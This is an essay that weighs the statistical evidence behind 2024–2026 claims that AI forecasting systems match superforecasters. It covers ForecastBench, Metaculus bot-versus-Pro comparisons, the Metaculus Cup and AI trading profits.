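The first claims that AI could match skilled human forecasters came from backtests, where a few leaked outcomes can change the result. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that their system had beaten the Metaculus crowd. Its lead was 0.0018 in Brier score over 177 questions, or 0.32 in total, which is less than the penalty for giving 40% to one event that happens. A single leaked answer could have produced that lead, and leaks were plausible because the system relied on Google's dates for the articles it retrieved. Halawi soon reported that the result did not replicate on another set of questions.

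*AIA Forecaster* presented better evidence for the claim in 2025. Its system had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The paper also reports leaks in 1.65% of the search results. If each forecast drew on 20 results and the leaks fell at random, 28% of the questions would have had at least one. Perfect answers to 3% of the questions would be enough to create a lead of 0.003.

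They also ran a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, but compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters, and acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to show which was more accurate. On a harder set of 1,610 market questions, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The system's forecasts therefore seem to have contained information that the prices didn't, which is an achievement, but a different one from matching superforecasters.

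### The claim of July 2026

The current dispute is about live forecasts, so leaked outcomes are a much smaller worry. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

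The claim covers only specialized systems, not chatbots without special tuning. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports Brier Index scores (higher is better) of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for the general public and a little over 61 for ordinary language models.

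The institute listed several caveats itself. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate, and the extrapolation gets less reliable over time. The ranking may change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The superforecasters' score also rests on less data than it appears to. Dominus counted 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions behind it. Each kind makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts as much as about nine dataset questions. If both kinds are equally noisy, the score is only as precise as one based on about 206 equally weighted outcomes.

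Even that assumes the outcomes are independent. The superforecasters answered 200 questions, 90 of them market questions, so the 521 dataset outcomes must come from about 110 questions, each scored at nearly five closing dates on average. If the later dates added no information, the total would be equivalent to about 150 independent questions. The effective number is somewhere between that and the full count of outcomes.

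On market questions alone, the standard error of the difference between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters is about 0.012. Market questions are half of the score, so the overall standard error is at least 0.006, and the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.017 or more. Superforecasters beat the general public by 0.025 in 2024. The test would probably have detected a gap that large, which would mean Cassi AI's system was no better than the public, but it could easily have missed a gap half that size.

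The institute also says that many AI systems probably outperform superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which scores only those questions. The claim is easier to believe because computers are well suited to looking up a data series and calculating a base rate. But early rankings on that leaderboard don't always last. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters in March, and only one still did by mid-April.

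### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week after the institute's post and argued that AI systems had been compared with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve checking one at a time.

**The human forecasts date from 2024.** Nobody knows which way this biases the comparison. Superforecasters in 2026 can use AI for research, which should make them better than they were in 2024. But on market questions, ForecastBench compares humans and machines by how much each beats the market price. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, a lead of 0.02 is harder to get now, and the comparison is unfair to the machines. This is quite possible, because prediction markets have grown a lot since then.

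**The superforecasters could not update their forecasts.** The AI systems also give only one forecast per market question, so this matters less to the comparison. It would matter to a client who wants a probability kept up to date for months, though an AI system can also do that at low cost.

The strongest objection is that the superforecasters in the ForecastBench study worked mostly alone. Good Judgment points to randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals, and says that a typical order gets at least 16 superforecasters, compared with about eight per question in the study. The institute took the median of the individual forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a group but none of the benefit of discussion. So even a perfect tie on ForecastBench would not show that AI matches superforecasters working as they usually do.

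**Some market questions aren't about politics or judgment.** The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events. Good Judgment replies that the examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a climate database could answer about as well as a panel of experts.

Some systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the top-ranked systems do this, and Dominus explored it a month later.

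### What the market price contributes

The simplest entry on ForecastBench's market questions would copy the price it was shown. In August 2026, Dominus calculated that this entry would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and called that score the copier line. An entry that scores below this line would have done better by copying the price.

Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below the copier line. This is consistent with the stricter test, which compares entries with the newer price that ForecastBench uses for scoring. In that test, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did demonstrably better. The superforecasters were 4.7 points above the copier line, and Cassi AI's system was 5.7 points above.

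To see how much the price helps, Dominus compared runs in which the institute gave its own baseline models the same questions with and without the price. Across 2,916 matched pairs, the models' median score was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Scores improved in 29 of 30 runs. Yet the models still scored below the copier line, so their changes to the price made it worse on average.

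This experiment probably exaggerates how much a good system depends on the price, because the baseline models had no access to news. A person who hadn't read any news would also do badly without the price. Nobody has published the same experiment for Cassi AI's system or the other leading entries, so we don't know how well they would do on questions that no market covers.

The best-documented case of copying is GPT-4.5. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation, because well-informed forecasters usually agree with the market even without copying. For example, if prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a forecaster who typically differs from them by 12 points in either direction still has a correlation of about 0.95.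 A correlation of 0.994 corresponds to a typical difference of about 4 points.

For that reason, it's hard to say how many other systems copy the market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95, but only nine had one above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. It may have copied the price, looked up a newer one, or agreed with the traders about events that were nearly certain.

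However, copying these market prices can't explain the top result. Even if an entry could submit the newer price every time, it would score only 72.3, and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6. The system may have used a better price from another market, since the same event can attract little trading on Manifold and a lot on Polymarket. Otherwise, its lead came from skill or luck.

The human forecasters also saw the market prices. One superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". The market half of ForecastBench therefore compares how much people and models improve on a price that both can see. The comparison is fair, but it tests a narrower skill than forecasting without a market price.

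The comparison also uses very little human data. On the 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, which gives the superforecasters a total lead of about 1.0 when summed over all the questions. If the market gave an event 10%, the superforecasters gave it 60%, and it happened, that one question would add 0.65 to their lead, so two such questions would account for more than the whole lead. The institute centred its comparison on this human score because it had no other.

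The 57 resolved questions may not be typical of the original 90 either, because the first questions to resolve can have a higher share of Yes outcomes than the full set. This would favour whichever side gave those questions higher probabilities.

### Interest rates and Senate seats

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Harford reports that the AI did no better or worse than the market. According to Good Judgment's summary, the test was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on what the model could have known. A system that repeats the market price will perform the same as the market, and the summary reports that this system, by its own explanations, relied heavily on trackers of market prices.

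Good Judgment contrasts this with its own record. Its *Alternative data* quotes a Financial Times finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, the superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI test covered about 14 decisions. A forecaster who rounds 92% up to 100% will usually look better than one who doesn't. If the market's 92% were exactly right at each of 14 meetings, the overconfident forecaster would still have a 31% chance of beating the market at all of them. The decisions also came from one economic period and depended on much the same inflation and employment figures. The results are therefore weak evidence that superforecasters beat the market,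 and even weaker evidence that they beat AI.

A more recent success by human forecasters has the same problem. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. About four fifths of that lead came from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did and the Democrat won. One election isn't enough to tell whether they judged each state better or were slightly more optimistic about Democrats everywhere in a year when that improved their score.

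### Humans and bots on the same questions

FutureEval avoids the main weaknesses of the ForecastBench comparison. Metaculus' Pro Forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions at about the same time, so nobody has to extrapolate from 2024. The Pros have three days and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which meets Good Judgment's objection about teamwork. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The bots answer during the last hour and a half of the three days, so they may have slightly fresher news than a Pro who answered early and didn't update.

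These are the bot team's average head-to-head scores against the Pro team, where a negative score means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
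| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is reconstructed from p-values. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring implies nearly the same standard error.

The bots' score of −20 in the second quarter of 2025 meant that when the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. Metaculus saw no clear trend in the bots' favour at the time. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk by nearly 19 points, or about four standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead as support, but the spring results did not appear until September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

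The summer result looks closer to equality than the spring one, but it is weaker evidence of equality. Its 90% interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, so it would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, which the spring result passes. If we pool the two seasons and treat all the questions as independent, the average is about −1.0, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to 1.6. At −3.6, the bots would give the actual outcome about 58% when the Pros give it 60%, a difference few users would care about.

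However, the comparison is between teams, and Metaculus builds the bot team from the ten bots that did best on other questions that season. A bot picked at random does much worse than that team. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros.

Individual bots also trail the individual Pros. In a combined spring ranking, Pros took nine of the top ten places. In summer they took six, including the top four. Luck affects such rankings more than it affects the team scores. If ten Pros and ten equally good bots finished in random order, the Pros would take the top four places about 4% of the time. This would be more likely if the Pros' scores rise and fall together, as they probably do when forecasters can read each other's reasoning. Still, the rankings suggest that the best people remain a little ahead of the best single bots, and that combining ten bots makes up most of the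 difference.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from the software around the models. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that gave one prompt to OpenAI's o3 placed second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of that kind placed 18th out of 173. This fits the ForecastBench scores, where specialized systems, unlike ordinary models, are level with superforecasters.

FutureEval's questions all resolve within months, and most are not about rare events. The bots' gains on those questions are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2035.

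### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete on about 50 questions a season. Humans took first and second place in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot called laertes was first on August 20, with the summer Cup still running, and bots held five of the top ten places. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance that a bot would win that Cup at 15%. De Neufville works with Preseen, but warns that these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head comparisons.

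The warning is right, because 50 questions are far too few to tell the leaders apart. When Alexander looked at the summer standings in July, only two of the humans from spring's top ten were in the top ten again, along with two of the bots. Preseen-Chestnut, which also did well in spring, was 40th.

A large number of entrants can also make a rank sound better than it is. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the bottom half.

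The Cup shows that bots can compete with very good human forecasters on live questions, which was doubtful in 2024, but it can't show which group is better. The Metaculus autumn Cup runs until January 1, 2027, so its standings won't be final before then.

### What trading profits can prove

Trading results can be strong evidence against luck. The founder Alexander met said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. If prices are fair, no betting strategy changes the average amount of money a trader ends up with, so the chance of ever making that much from $35 is at most 35 divided by 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. Even if 1,000 AI projects had tried, the chance that any of them would succeed by luck is below 2%.

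So if the story is true and the founder added no other money along the way, the AI almost certainly found prices that were wrong. That's a big "if", because Alexander gives only the founder's account and no trading record. Another company told Alexander that it had beaten the stock market by 25%. For that claim, the same limit is 1 divided by 1.25, or 80%, so a trader with no skill could easily have done it. The portfolio was market-neutral, meaning it was built not to depend on whether the whole market rose or fell, so a general boom is an unlikely explanation. But Alexander doesn't say how long the record was or how much the portfolio's value swung, and nobody can work out how likely luck was without those figures.

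Neither profit shows that the AI's probabilities are as good as a superforecaster's. Alexander suggests that an AI can make money mainly because it is fast and tireless. A person might need hours to find and study one mispriced market, while a program can bet on hundreds a week. A program with ordinary judgment could make a lot of money that way if nobody else had studied those markets. The Kalshi founder didn't expect to repeat the profit, because the AI had already taken the easiest gains and similar programs were now competing for the rest.

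Alexander also reports that Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance. From these results, Alexander guesses that the best bots are very slightly ahead in finance and the best humans are very slightly ahead elsewhere. The guess is reasonable, but no live test is large enough to confirm either part.

### The missing superforecaster round

The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it as of early December. The round would be the most useful addition to the evidence, because humans and current AI systems could answer the same questions on the same day. When Alexander wrote on November 19 that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, the latest ForecastBench evidence was still the July post.

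A new round would remove the need to extrapolate, but it would need enough questions to detect a small gap in accuracy. If the superforecasters and an AI system typically differ by 10 percentage points on even-chance questions, 200 independent questions can reliably detect a gap of 0.02 in Brier score, but detecting a gap of 0.01 takes nearly 800. In a round of the same size as the last one, the two could therefore be "indistinguishable" again. Good Judgment would also like the humans to work in teams and update their forecasts, and the questions to come from real decision makers.

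Until then, the evidence looks like this:

| Claim | Outcomes behind it | Dependence | Leakage risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues' system beats the Metaculus crowd (2024) | 177 | Unknown | High | Unsupported; did not replicate |
| *AIA Forecaster* equals superforecasters (2025) | Two past ForecastBench rounds; 64 live markets against the price | Live markets all from 12 days | Moderate in the backtest, low in the live test | Suggestive |
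| Leading systems equal superforecasters on ForecastBench | 57 market and 521 dataset outcomes for the humans | High for dataset questions, which repeat at several dates | Low, though everyone saw market prices | Plausible, but the test could miss a gap of up to about 0.017 |
| An AI system beats superforecasters on market questions | The same 57 for the humans | Unknown | Low | Not shown |
| AI equals the market on Fed decisions | About 14 | High | Moderate | Too few outcomes, and the AI leaned on market prices |
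| The best ten bots together equal a team of Pros | 99 in spring 2026, plus the summer questions | Probably modest | Very low | Best supported; any gap is probably small |
| The best single bot equals the best Pros | The same questions | Probably modest | Very low | Doubtful; Pros held the top four places in summer |
| Bots can compete for the Metaculus Cup | About 50 a season | Some | Very low | Supported, but says little about who is better |
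| AI traders have beaten market prices | No published record | Unknown | Very low | Likely on Kalshi if the account is true; no comparison with superforecasters |
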